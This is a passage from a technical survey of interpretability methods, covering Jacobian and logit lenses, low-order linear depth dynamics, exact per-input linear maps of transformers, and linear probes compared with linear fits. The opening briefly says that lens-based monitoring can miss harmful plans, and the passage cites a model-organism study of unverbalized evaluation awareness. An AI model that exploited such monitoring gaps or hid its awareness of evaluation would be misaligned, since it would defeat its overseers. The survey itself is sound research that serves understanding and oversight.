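Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that monitoring a model with the lens is enough to detect every harmful plan. Practised behaviour may bypass the directions that the lens can read, and a plan may involve a concept with no single-token name. The readout is also an unordered list, so it can contain "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing how they are related. Some readouts make no sense, and the researchers haven't measured how often this happens.

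In roughly the first third of the network, the readouts are mostly noise. This could be a property of the model, or the averaged Jacobian could be inaccurate so far from the output. In an experiment that didn't rely on the lens, researchers blended the input vectors of two country names in varying proportions. Early states changed smoothly with the proportions, but from about 38% of the depth, where readable content begins, states switched sharply from one country to the other. So something in the model does change at that depth, although earlier layers could still contain concepts that the lens misses.

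The main theoretical criticism, made by Ostrow and colleagues, is still that averaging hides effects that vary between contexts. If the model uses a concept one way in recipes and another way in legal texts, the concept could be important in both and still be absent from the readout.

Barez and colleagues also list the restriction to single tokens as a limitation, but they consider the lens useful for interventions and say the logit and tuned lenses largely are not. The experiments by Gurnee and colleagues suggest a smaller difference between the lens and the logit lens. They found the logit lens quite useful in practice, and it picked up much of the same content in later layers.

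Others have begun to reproduce the results on open models. A Hugging Face community article, *J-Space* (2026), applied both lenses to the 34-layer Gemma 3 4B with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the Jacobian lens, "spiders" appeared at layer 21, and a spider-related token ranked first from layer 22 to 24. With the logit lens, "spider" appeared only after layer 26. This agrees with the claim that the Jacobian lens works earlier in the network, but a readout for one prompt can't show whether Gemma uses the direction.

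*Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) has since fitted the lens to Mamba, a family of language models that carry information forward in a recurrent state instead of using attention. Other papers have added controls that make it harder to find a meaningful word by chance. *Silent Dissent* (2026), a study of AI agents that give in to a majority, measures how often the relevant entity is among the top 100 tokens and subtracts the rate for an unrelated entity. It fixed the range of layers in advance. It also refitted the Gemma lens on the instruction-tuned model, using 100 text sequences, because the available lens came from the base model. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) likewise chose its layers independently of the labels it predicts. This matters because it tests 22 readouts at 11 points in the text, and the best of 242 scores would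 look good even if no readout were informative.

### Thirty-two dimensions for the depth of GPT-2

The lenses keep the full width of the residual stream. In *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge*, Nettasinghe and Joseph (2026) ask whether a much smaller linear system can predict how a change at one layer affects the end of the network. They treat depth as time and the last token's state as the state of the system.

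For each of ten two-way classification tasks, such as positive against negative reviews, they compute a concept direction v_ℓ at every layer ℓ from the difference between the average states of the two classes. They then describe each state with only 32 numbers. The first is its coordinate along the concept direction. The other 31 belong to directions that a push along the concept direction tends to reach in later layers, which they find by carrying the push forward through averaged Jacobians. If P_ℓ holds the 32 directions and A_ℓ is the layer's Jacobian for one prompt, the small system uses

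Ā_ℓ = P_ℓ₊₁ᵀ A_ℓ P_ℓ

in place of A_ℓ. This is a 32 × 32 matrix for each layer and prompt, where GPT-2 Large needs one with 1,280 rows and columns. Multiplying the small matrices gives the predicted effect, or gain, of a push at any layer on the final state's concept score.

To measure the real gain, Nettasinghe and Joseph add and subtract 0.1 times the concept direction before a given layer of the full model, take the difference between the final concept scores, and divide by 0.2. Repeating this at every layer gives a curve. They compare it with the predicted curve by correlation, using different prompts for the prediction and the measurement. The averages over tasks and three random seeds were approximately:

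| Model | Layers | Rank correlation | Linear correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 24 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| GPT-2 Large | 36 | 0.995 | 0.997 |

The agreement for GPT-2 Large is striking, but it is weaker evidence of linearity than the title suggests. In GPT-2, earlier tokens can't attend to later ones, so changing the last token's state affects no other token. By the chain rule, the full Jacobians would therefore predict the effect of a sufficiently small change exactly, however nonlinear the layers are. The experiment tests whether 32 dimensions are enough to capture that effect, and whether the average over one set of prompts applies to another. The result is still informative, and it fits Fernando and Guitchounts' finding that a few directions dominate the response of a whole stack of layers.

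Correlation also ignores scale, so a predicted curve whose values are all exactly double the true values would still have a correlation of 1. For some tasks, the gain rises almost steadily with depth, so any rising curve gets a high rank correlation.

Nettasinghe and Joseph present the increase with model size as a scaling principle. The principle is based on three models from one family, with most of the increase between the second and third, and the trend isn't uniform across tasks. The number of layers also increases with model size. They acknowledge that the system is local to each prompt and isn't a general law of how transformers compute.

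They also use the predicted gains to steer the model. If g_k is the gain at layer k, pushing each layer in proportion to g_k shifts the concept score by a given amount with the smallest sum of squared pushes. With two layers whose gains are 1 and 2, a shift of 1 requires pushes of 0.2 and 0.4, whose squares sum to 0.20. The sum is 0.22 for equal pushes and 1 for pushing only the first layer. In GPT-2 Large, equal pushes at all layers often gave a sum two to five times as large as the schedule from the small system did, and pushing only the last layer frequently gave one ten times as large. A schedule based on the measured gains would be a useful further baseline, because measuring them takes only two runs per layer for each prompt and requires no Jacobians.

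## What does an exact linear map for a single input explain?

The lenses apply one matrix to every text. A researcher can instead compute a new matrix for each input that reproduces the network's output for that input exactly. In some networks, this matrix is the ordinary Jacobian. In a transformer, the researcher must first freeze parts of the calculation. The match is then exact by construction, however complicated the computation is, so other tests are needed to determine whether the matrix explains anything.

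### ReLU networks are linear in pieces

Take a small network with two inputs and two hidden units:

f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2 ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

The network computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1, and 0 when both or neither are. If s is the sum of the inputs, the output is 0 when s is below 0, s when s is between 0 and 1, and 2 − s when s is above 1. In each of these three regions the network is exactly affine, meaning that it multiplies the input by a fixed matrix and adds a fixed offset. *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2020) also uses an XOR network with three linear regions as its example.

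Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, extend the formula W₂DW₁, which we met for a single MLP block, to any number of layers. If D_k records which units in hidden layer k are on for an input x, then

f(z) = Vz + a, with V = W_{L+1} D_L W_L … D₁ W₁

for every input z that leaves the same units on. Each unit adds one condition, that its own input stays on the same side of zero, so the region around x is a polytope, a shape with flat sides. The network stays piecewise affine with convolutions, pooling and skip connections. *Expressivity Saturation* (2026) defines an affine region as a maximal connected set, with a non-empty interior, on which the network is affine.

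V is the Jacobian and is exact throughout the region, so it can support conclusions about untested inputs. Hein and colleagues used it to prove that, under a mild condition, scaling up almost any input eventually makes a ReLU classifier almost certain of some class, because the outermost regions extend to infinity and differences between class scores keep growing there. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (2018) treats each region's linear classifier as the explanation of the network's decisions in that region.

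The difficulty is the number of regions. *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* cites experiments in which this number typically grew in proportion to the number of hidden units raised to the power of the input dimension. At that rate, doubling the hidden units would multiply the number of regions by 4 for a network with two inputs and by 2⁷⁶⁸ for one with 768.

### Why biases matter

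At the input (0.8, 0.9), both hidden units of the XOR network are on and the output is 0.3. The Jacobian is (−1, −1), and multiplying it by the input gives −1.7. The difference of 2 is the offset, which comes from the second unit's bias, the constant −1 inside it.

Mohan, Simoncelli and colleagues (2019), in *Robust and interpretable blind image denoising via bias-free convolutional neural networks*, removed all of them from networks that clean up noisy photographs. Without biases, doubling the input doubles every hidden number and switches no unit on or off, so the output doubles too. In general f(αx) = αf(x) for any α ≥ 0. Differentiating both sides with respect to α at α = 1 gives

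J(x)x = f(x)

Without bias terms, the Jacobian alone reproduces the network's output. Mohan and colleagues also found that bias-free networks worked well at noise levels far outside their training range, where the same networks with biases failed.

The matrices were interpretable. Each row contains the weights with which the network averages noisy pixels to estimate one clean pixel. The averages covered uniform areas of the image without crossing edges, and they widened as the noise increased. For ten test images, most singular values were close to zero, and the output directions with larger singular values resembled features of the clean image. The number of directions that the network kept was roughly inversely proportional to the noise. Exactness does not guarantee that a matrix will be interpretable, since an exact matrix can have meaningless rows.

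### Freezing a transformer

A modern transformer isn't piecewise affine, because of its curved activation functions, attention weights and normalisation steps. Normalisation alone is enough to make the equation above fail. Multiplying a vector by a positive number leaves its normalised version unchanged, so the same differentiation gives J(x)x = 0 (ignoring the tiny constant that prevents division by zero), which means that the true Jacobian of a normalisation step times its input reproduces none of the output.

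Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, gets around this by writing every operation as A(x)x, a matrix that depends on the input times the input itself. For one particular text, A(x) is frozen at the value it took when the model ran, and only the other x counts as a variable:

| Operation | Frozen | Still variable |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | The size that divides the vector | The vector |
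| SiLU, x · sigmoid(x) | sigmoid(x) | x |
| Gated MLP, SiLU(Wx) times Zx | SiLU(Wx) | Zx |
| Attention | The softmax weights | The token vectors that they combine |

Freezing changes only the derivatives, so the model's output stays the same. Differentiating the frozen computation gives the detached Jacobian, with one matrix for each input token:

y = J₁x₁ + J₂x₂ + … + J_k x_k

Here the x's are the token embeddings and y is the final vector, from which the model computes its next-token scores. In Llama 3.2 3B, each matrix has 3,072 rows and 3,072 columns, so describing a single prediction from eight tokens takes about 75 million numbers.

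The linear layers must have no biases, for the same reason as in the denoisers. Many recent open models meet this condition, but GPT-2 has biases, so its frozen computation would need an extra offset.

Golden tested the reconstruction on Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, and on several others, including Phi 4 and OLMo 2. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, also tested a compressed Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. In calculations with about 16 significant digits, the reconstructed output matched the real one within a tolerance of 10⁻¹³, whereas the ordinary Jacobian's reconstruction was far from it. In the earlier version, the relative error was around 10⁻⁶ with 7 digits and 10⁻³ with 3. The error shrinks as the arithmetic becomes more precise, as expected if it is only rounding error.

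### Exact at one point, worse beside it

Freezing the sigmoid in the SiLU function, x · sigmoid(x), can give the wrong derivative. At x = 1, sigmoid(x) is 0.731, so the frozen map multiplies any input by 0.731. The true derivative is 0.928, because raising x also raises the sigmoid.

| x | SiLU(x) | Frozen map from x = 1 | Derivative at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| 1.1 | 0.825 | 0.804 | 0.824 |
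| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.197 |
| −1 | −0.269 | −0.731 | −1.124 |

The last column gives the tangent line's prediction, which is the known output at x = 1 plus the derivative times the change in x. At x = 1.1, the frozen map's error is about fourteen times as large as the tangent's. The frozen map is more accurate for the larger changes in the last two rows, and it is exact at zero because it always passes through the origin. It is therefore unsuitable for predicting small changes, but it may help estimate what happens when an input is removed.

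Golden calls the models "pointwise" linear rather than piecewise linear, and says that the matrix would be extremely different even a short distance from the input.

### Many matrices reproduce the same output

An exact reconstruction doesn't determine the matrix. Suppose a gated unit multiplies two inputs, x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3, to produce 6. Freezing x₁ gives the map (0, 2), which assigns all the credit to x₂, while freezing x₂ gives (3, 0), which assigns it all to x₁. The average of the two maps, (1.5, 1), splits the credit equally. All three give exactly 6, while the true derivative, (3, 2), gives 12. In gated MLP blocks, Golden freezes the branch with the activation function, so the credit goes to the other branch. That convention is reasonable, but we can't tell from the model's output whether it is the right one.

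There is also a trivial solution. For any nonzero input x and output y, the matrix

yxᵀ / ‖x‖²

maps x exactly to y. It has rank one and contains no information about how the network got from one to the other. Golden's matrices do contain such information, since they are built from the model's weights. But a model with random weights would pass the reconstruction test just as well, so passing it is no evidence that the computation is simple or that we have understood it.

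### What do the singular vectors show?

Golden also cites low rank and readable singular vectors as evidence. He decodes output directions with the model's unembedding matrix and input directions by finding the most similar token embeddings. Given "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicted "most". The strongest output directions decoded to words such as "most" and "first", and the strongest input directions to "bridge", "Marin" and "is", along with tokens that had no clear connection to the prompt.

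Some of this would happen anyway. The output vector decodes to "most" and is a weighted sum of the output directions, so if only a few directions contribute much, some of them will probably point towards "most". The trivial matrix gives even clearer results, since its only output direction decodes to the prediction and its only input direction decodes to the token it was built from. Words found in neither the prompt nor the prediction are more interesting. At successive layers of Llama 3.1 8B, the earlier version found general words about bridges, then places around San Francisco, and finally the predicted word, "Golden".

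In the published paper's example from Qwen 3 14B, the decoded words become clear by about layer 25, with "bridge", "exit" and "highway", and the predicted word "only" is prominent later. The earlier version printed several of the same word lists as results for Qwen 3 8B, so it's unclear which model they describe. Golden compares the appearance of readable words to a phase change. But the words are decoded with the unembedding matrix, which the logit lens also uses. We have seen that this can fail on early layers because they use different coordinates, so the words may become readable partly because the decoder works better on later layers.

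Golden also compared Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 4B on 100 short phrases. In 21 of them, the strongest direction in both models decoded to common continuations, such as "the" and "a" after "To see". For "The broken", one of Qwen's weaker directions decoded to Chinese words for bicycle, vase, necklace and window. Golden writes that such non-English words appear "in nearly every example", but counts them in only 38 phrases. In 14 phrases, Llama's words seemed more abstract than Qwen's, from which he infers that Llama has a deeper grasp of nuance in English. A few word lists are weak evidence for this, and a blind comparison with words from unrelated prompts would be more convincing.

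Golden measures rank by the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. For the first token, it averaged 1.06 in Llama and 1.01 in Qwen. He concludes that a few singular vectors can approximate the whole computation. But as we saw with effective rank, an input that lies mostly along the weaker directions can still get most of its output from them, even when the rank measure is low. Rebuilding y from only the strongest directions and measuring the error would test the claim directly.

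### Steering with a frozen matrix

An intervention could provide stronger evidence, and Golden tried one. He computed the detached Jacobian up to a middle layer for the phrase "The Golden Gate", applied it to the embeddings of a different prompt, and mixed the result into that prompt's own state:

new state = λ f(x_new) + (1 − λ) J(x_steer) x_new

Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with a description of the Golden Gate Bridge. Gemma 3 12B continued a sentence about a trip to New York with a mention of a Broadway show named after the bridge. Llama 3.1 8B's output mentioned a trail of that name in the Grand Canyon.

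The paper calls these three examples pilot results, but also says their success validates the detached Jacobian as capturing real semantic representations. An ordinary steering vector might have worked equally well. If one singular value dominates J, J maps almost every input to nearly the same direction, so the method amounts to adding a steering vector whose strength varies with the prompt. A simple control would be to mix in the middle-layer state from "The Golden Gate" itself.

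### Testing frozen maps against interventions

The best evidence for freezing comes from a related method, *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025), which estimates the results of activation patching. In activation patching, a researcher copies a component's activation from one run of a model into another and measures how the output changes. Running every patch takes a lot of compute, so researchers often estimate the effect by multiplying the change in activation by the derivative of the output. RelP replaces the derivative with a coefficient from a partly frozen network. It freezes nearly the same terms as Golden's method but splits the credit equally between the two branches of a gate.

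The comparison used 100 pairs of sentences like "After Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a book to", where the model should answer "Anna". The second sentence in each pair swapped the names. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.006 for the derivative and 0.956 for RelP. RelP also did better in the other seven models, with smaller gains for attention outputs.

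Exact reconstruction doesn't guarantee this result. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues attribute the derivative's poor performance to noisy gradients and normalisation. The SiLU example suggests another possible reason, which is that the derivative is only reliable for small changes and swapping a name is a large one. The test covers one task with three sentence templates, and a high correlation doesn't mean that the predicted effects have the right size. The test supports using freezing to estimate which components matter, but not the stronger claim that the frozen matrices describe how the model works.

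### The case for many linear models

Golden argues that a separate linear model for every input is easier to study than one nonlinear network. Golden, Sandler and York (2025) describe this in *Equivalent linear mappings of deep networks are a promising path for biology* as exchanging an extremely difficult mathematical problem for a challenging data problem. Unlike sparse autoencoders, the method needs no extra training. Computing the full matrices for an eight-token prompt in Llama 3.2 3B takes about ten seconds. A faster method that finds only the strongest directions can handle longer texts.

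Golden also argues that the poor fit at nearby points matters less for language models, because their inputs are words and nobody needs to know what happens between two embeddings. This is a fair point about tiny changes, but people who want to understand a prediction often ask how it would differ if one word were changed. Replacing "Marin" with "Oakland" changes the attention weights and gates, so the old matrices no longer apply and have to be recomputed.

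Golden and colleagues checked a collection of matrices against known effects by training networks on simulated genetic data, in which they knew how each gene variant contributed. Averaging the Jacobians over the test data recovered these effects accurately, and averaging over combinations of variants recovered the interactions between pairs. The networks used ReLU-type activations without biases, so nothing had to be frozen and each matrix was a true Jacobian, valid throughout its region.

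## What do linear fits show that trained probes miss, and the reverse?

To train a probe, a researcher has to choose a property and label examples of it. A linear fit needs no labels, but it produces only a matrix and an error, neither of which identifies a property. A small artificial example shows what each method finds.

### A layer that computes something new

Suppose a state has three coordinates and holds two independent features, a and b. Each is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the third coordinate is empty:

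h = (a, b, 0)

The layer multiplies the features and writes the product c = ab into the empty coordinate:

h′ = (a, b, ab)

The product is +1 when a equals b and −1 when they differ. Probes for a and b are 100% accurate before and after the layer, so a researcher who trains only these two probes sees no change.

A linear fit reproduces a and b perfectly but fails on c, which equals ab. The covariance of ab with a is the average of a²b. Since a² = 1, this is the average of b, which is zero. The covariance with b is zero for the same reason. The best linear prediction of c is therefore 0 for every token, with an R² of 0. The fit explains two thirds of the variance in the whole state and none of the variance in the layer update. From this, the researcher learns that the layer writes something that is not a linear function of its input, and where it does so, without having guessed what to look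 for.

The researcher needs a probe for "a equals b" to name the new feature. A linear classifier can get at most three of the four combinations of a and b right (75%) before the layer, and all four after it. The fit error is +1 on texts where a equals b and −1 on the others, so reading and comparing the two groups may help the researcher think of this label. This comparison could be difficult in a language model. Balogh found that the tokens that needed a block's nonlinearity in one text mostly didn't need it in another.

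The same reasoning covers any layer that depends on two such features. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, use the fact that every function of a and b has the form

g₀ + a g₁ + b g₂ + ab g₃

where the g's are fixed vectors. A linear fit captures the first three terms, and the fit error is the last one. With ten features instead of two there are 1,024 terms, of which only 11 are linear, so a large fit error leaves 1,013 products to choose from.

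Both methods understate the new computation if the features are unbalanced. If a is +1 in 90% of texts, ab equals b in 90% of them, so the linear fit explains 64% of the variance in c by predicting 0.8b. A linear classifier on the layer's input can predict whether a equals b with 95% accuracy, because the one combination it gets wrong occurs in only 5% of texts.

### A layer that only moves a feature

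Now suppose the layer moves a from the first coordinate to the third:

h′ = (0, b, a)

If the researcher trains a new probe for a at each layer, accuracy stays at 100%, which doesn't reveal that a has moved from the first coordinate to the third. The linear fit is also perfect, but its matrix shows the move because the third output coordinate depends only on the first input coordinate. The matrix doesn't show whether the layer rotates the whole space, because the third input coordinate never varied and the data don't establish how the layer would transform it.

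Probes can also show that a layer has moved a feature to a different direction, if the researcher checks more than each probe's accuracy on the activations it was trained on. The probe trained on the layer's input drops to chance on the output, and the probe trained on the output has different weights. This comparison works only for features the researcher has labelled, whereas the fitted matrix covers every direction in which the sample varies.

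Flat probe accuracy also occurs in real networks. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) trains probes on a transformer that solves number puzzles with 81 cells. The 243 probes for the state of groups of cells are almost perfect by layer 4 and stay that way. Probes for which digits could still go in each cell get much worse at layer 8, so the network is still changing its states after the group probes' accuracy has levelled off. *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026) likewise reports that probes for the hidden variables of an artificial grammar reach their full accuracy by the middle layer.

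### The right label

The board game Othello provides a real example of "a equals b". *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes experiments on a GPT model trained on game records. Linear probes for whether a stone was black or white reached only 62% to 75% accuracy, while probes for whether it belonged to the player about to move reached 99% by the fourth layer. A stone belongs to that player when its colour equals the player's colour, so linear probes could read whether the two colours matched more accurately than they could read the stone's colour. Someone who had probed only for black and white might have concluded that the model represents the board nonlinearly.

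With the right labels, researchers can use probes to trace a computation step by step. In *Addition in Four Movements* (2025), separate probes at each layer of a language model predict the carries and the digits of a sum. A carry is a nonlinear function of the digits, since it appears only when they add up to ten or more. A large error in a linear fit might have pointed to the layer that computes the carry, but only the probe could identify it as a carry. The labels required custom-built datasets, and the study treats probe accuracy at or near 100% as the sign that the model has formed a clear representation.

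### Splitting a probe's score

The two methods can be combined. Let A be the fitted matrix and e the fit error, and subtract the means so that no offset is needed:

h′ = Ah + e

A linear probe on the later state computes w′·h′, which splits into two parts:

w′·h′ = (Aᵀw′)·h + w′·e

The term (Aᵀw′)·h is the part of the score that the layer carried over linearly, and it is a probe on the earlier state with weights Aᵀw′. The term w′·e is new at this layer. The fit error is uncorrelated with h on the data used for the fit, so the variances of the two terms add up to the variance of the score, and we can calculate what share of that variance is new. No published study seems to have used this decomposition to compare the two methods.

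For the layer that adds ab, least-squares probes give:

| Probe on h′ | Carried over | New | New share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | a | 0 | 0% |
| a equals b | 0 | ab | 100% |
| a and b are both +1 | (a + b)/2 | ab/2 | 33% |

The last probe's target is +1 when both features are +1 and −1 otherwise, which equals (a + b + ab − 1)/2. A linear classifier can separate these cases before the layer, because a + b is 2 only when both features are +1. Accuracy therefore stays at 100%, although a third of the variance in the later probe's score is new. For the layer that moves a, the formula maps the new probe's weights (0, 0, 1) back to (1, 0, 0), the old location of a.

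The split describes only one particular probe, and a different probe on h′ could use only a + b, classify equally well and have no new part. In a transformer, anything attention brings in from other tokens also counts as new, even if the layer merely copies it.

A researcher could also train probes on e instead of h′. In the example, a probe on e can't recover a at all but recovers "a equals b" perfectly. Most probing studies use the residual stream, which may not be the best choice. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) compares probes on different parts of each layer in vision and language models. Choosing the best combination of layer and part improved classification substantially more than choosing the best layer of the residual stream.

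### What has a layer discarded?

We can also fit a linear map backwards, predicting a layer's input from its output. If a layer deletes b, so that h′ = (a, 0, 0), the forward fit has an R² of 1, because the output contains only a, which is already in the input. The backward fit recovers a but not b, so its R² is 1/2. A probe for b would also detect the loss, but only if someone thought to look for b.

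Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, made such fits for nine image classifiers. Each output position of a convolutional layer depends on a small patch of the previous layer's output, so they recorded one patch from each of 40,000 images and solved for the linear map that best reconstructed the patches from the layer's output. They scored the maps on patches from 8,000 other images. Among layers whose filters cover more than one position, R² was close to 1 for the first layer but only 0.1 to 0.4 for the last in seven of the nine networks.

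Much of this decline comes from having too few output channels. Scores were lower where the input patches varied along more directions relative to the number of output channels. Four ResNet-50 layers with identical dimensions scored 0.52, 0.85, 0.52 and 0.38. The patches entering the layer that scored 0.85 varied along about half as many directions as those entering the other three.

Training made little difference to how much of their input the layers preserved. When Spiridonov and colleagues repeated the measurement with random weights in the layer, the trained layers preserved slightly less on average in 10 of 13 networks. The mean difference ranged from −0.10 to +0.04, so a high score alone is almost no evidence of what a layer has learned. A low score doesn't prove that the information is gone, because the scores exclude the skip connection, which may preserve what the convolution loses,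 and because nonlinear decoders recovered more than linear ones in layers with too few channels.

### Do large fit errors mark important computation?

Fit errors should contain things that affect the model's predictions if they are to guide researchers to new computation. *On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models*, Jun-Sik Yoo's preprint that used the nearest-neighbour fits described earlier, is the most direct test of this. Yoo used seven models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters (DistilGPT2, four Pythia models and two Mamba models) and collected about 17,000 pairs of input and output states per layer from Wikipedia text. Yoo fitted each map to the 64 states most similar to the token's own state, and measured the change in the model's output with the KL divergence.

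The rank correlation between the size of the error and the change in output, averaged over layers, was:

| Model | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.91 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.84 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.80 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.88 |
| Mamba-130M | 0.61 |
| Mamba-370M | 0.87 |
| DistilGPT2 | 0.32 |

Larger errors of almost any kind should change the output more, so these correlations don't establish that the important computation lies in what the maps miss. The obvious control is to add a random vector of the same length as the error to the true state and measure how much the output changes. Yoo doesn't report this control.

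The length of an error affects how much it changes a model's output, so a comparison with random directions is needed to show whether the error's direction matters too. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) scales the reconstruction errors of sparse autoencoders to different lengths and adds them to the model's states. The KL divergence between the original and altered outputs typically stays low for short errors and then rises steadily. The curves for autoencoders trained only to reconstruct activations are close to the random baseline, while the curves for those trained to preserve the model's output stay low and then rise sharply.

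The fit must also leave out the token's own state. A state has at least 512 coordinates, so a linear map can usually fit 64 examples exactly, and if the token were one of them, its error would be almost zero. Yoo doesn't say in the paper whether the fits excluded it. The errors in one comparison average 41% of the state's length, which suggests that they did, though restricting the map to a very low rank could also have caused errors that large.

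A bigger problem is that the maps in the main comparison have rank at most 64, so they can't copy a state with 512 or more coordinates. Even if a layer changed nothing, the map fitted to it would make errors, and these would be largest for tokens unlike their neighbours. The errors therefore reflect how unusual a token is as well as what the layer computes.

Yoo also divided tokens into three groups by the size of their error and compared the linear maps with small nonlinear networks:

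| Error group | Error, linear | Error, network | KL, linear | KL, network | Correlation, linear | Correlation, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.0006 | 0.0013 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Middle | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.0027 | 0.0019 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| High | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.0075 | 0.0025 | 0.06 | 0.53 |
| All | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.0036 | 0.0019 | 0.82 | 0.73 |

The linear correlation falls from 0.80 to 0.06 in the group with the largest errors. Some weakening is normal when tokens with similar errors are compared, but so large a drop is hard to explain that way. The size of the error therefore stops being informative where the linear description is worst and a guide would be most useful. In the bottom row, the networks had slightly larger errors than the linear maps but changed the output only half as much, so the direction of an error matters as well as its size.

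Yoo also argues that the errors are a distinct kind of component, since they often point more than 60 degrees away from the update that the linear map predicts. But least squares makes errors uncorrelated with predictions, so angles near 90 degrees are expected for almost any function.

The example with a and b shows that the correlation isn't needed either. The fit error there is (0, 0, ab), which contains everything the layer computed, but its length is 1 for every token and so can't correlate with anything.

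### Why do linear readouts work so often?

The success of linear probes is puzzling because the networks are nonlinear. Alain and Bengio attributed the rise in probe accuracy with depth to the last layer of an image classifier. That layer is a linear classifier, so the layers before it have to make the classes linearly separable.

*Why Linear Interpretability Works* extends this argument to the rest of a transformer. Attention heads and the output layer both multiply each token's vector by a matrix. The paper proves that any feature decoded through such a matrix must occupy the same subspace in every context. However, its definition of a "communicable" feature already requires that a linear operation can recover the feature. The theorem therefore describes the geometry of linearly readable features but does not predict which features will be linearly readable.

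In an experiment from the same paper, a two-layer transformer learned division modulo 97 with a small nonlinear network in place of the usual linear output layer. The model reached about 95% accuracy on validation data, while a linear probe on the same states reached only about 20%. With other random seeds, the model arranged the numbers in a circle, and the probe succeeded. So a nonlinear reader allows linear representations but doesn't require them. MLP blocks inside a transformer are also nonlinear readers, so this argument doesn't show that a feature only they use must be linear.

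The paper also derives a way to build probes without labelled examples, though the researcher still has to name the concept. The method uses a model's state for the word "France" as the direction for that concept, then checks for the same direction in phrases such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower". On Llama 3 8B, it identified animal classes with 84% accuracy and emotions with 52%, with six classes in each task. These results are for the best of about a thousand attention heads, so they may be partly due to luck.

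Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) argue in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* that a linear probe can succeed even on an untrained network, because a large enough collection of random nonlinear features contains a good linear readout of almost any smooth quantity. In their simulation, a probe on an untrained random network with about 100 hidden units predicted two hidden variables with an R² close to 1.

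One proposal is to reverse the probe and predict the whole state from the labels. In our example, a probe recovers a from h′ perfectly, but a explains only a third of the variance in h′. Together, a and b explain two thirds, and the product ab accounts for the rest. This reverse fit has the same form as a linear fit to the layer, with the researcher's labels in place of the previous state. If the labels capture everything in the previous state, as they do here, the two fits are identical.

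Kutluozen and colleagues tested DINOv3, a vision model, on artificial scenes with known positions of people and animals. The probes recovered 12 position coordinates from the model's state with an R² of 0.88, but the reverse fit, which predicts the state from those coordinates, had an R² of only 0.18. With random weights, the R² was as high as 0.66 for the probes and 0.02 for the reverse fit, so the reverse fit separated the trained model from the random one far more clearly. The reverse fit can't reach an R² of 1, because 12 coordinates can't linearly explain a state that varies in more than 12 directions. In one of the two drawing styles, the limit was 0.61 and the trained model reached 0.21. A low score also doesn't mean that positions are unimportant to the model, since a feature with little variance can still affect its output.

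Training may push features towards linearity as well. Yang and colleagues measure this linearity by finding the direction from a = −1 to a = +1 separately for states with b = +1 and b = −1, then taking the cosine similarity of the two directions. For h = (a, b, 0), the similarity is 1. For h′ = (a, b, ab), the directions are (2, 0, 2) and (2, 0, −2), so the similarity is 0. If a probe for a is trained only on texts with b = +1, it relies equally on the first and third coordinates of h′. On texts with b = −1, the contributions of these coordinates cancel out, and the probe does no better than chance. So a probe for a can detect the new computation after all, if the researcher tests it in a context it wasn't trained on.

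For a simple two-layer linear network, they prove that training ends with a similarity of

(1 − √(r_x r_y)) / (1 + √(r_x r_y))

where r_x is the strength of the product term relative to the feature's own term in the inputs, and r_y is the same ratio in the training targets. The similarity is 1 if either ratio is zero. Targets that simply label a and b separately have no product term, which would explain why classifiers so often develop linear features. Next-word prediction offers no such guarantee. In networks with ReLU, the result depends more on the inputs and less on the targets.

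*An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (2026) shows by construction that transformers can store grammatical structure in small linear subspaces. It does not show how ordinary training would produce such a solution.

### Tracing a probe's direction back

The weights Aᵀw′ take a probe back through a layer's linear fit, but they don't show where w′·e came from. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) address this with transcoders, networks trained to reproduce the output of MLP blocks from a small number of active features. They calculate how much each feature contributes to a probe's score for a given prompt, and apply this to probes for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B.

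The features show that a probe may detect something other than its label. Two features in the first layer, one for insults about mental capacity and one for expletives and slurs, accounted for most of the explainable signal in Gemma's toxicity probe. The most informative feature for sentiment responded almost equally to positive and negative reviews, so it seems to detect whether a text is a review. One of the main features for truthfulness responded to place names, which were common in false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin".

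Palit and colleagues then removed features that contributed to the probe's score but not to the model's next token:

| Model and probe | Score before | Score after | Next token changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, toxicity | 102.5 | 41.3 | 0% |
| Gemma, truthfulness | 41.9 | 29.8 | 25% |
| Llama, toxicity | 0.43 | −0.10 | 0% |
| Llama, truthfulness | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0% |

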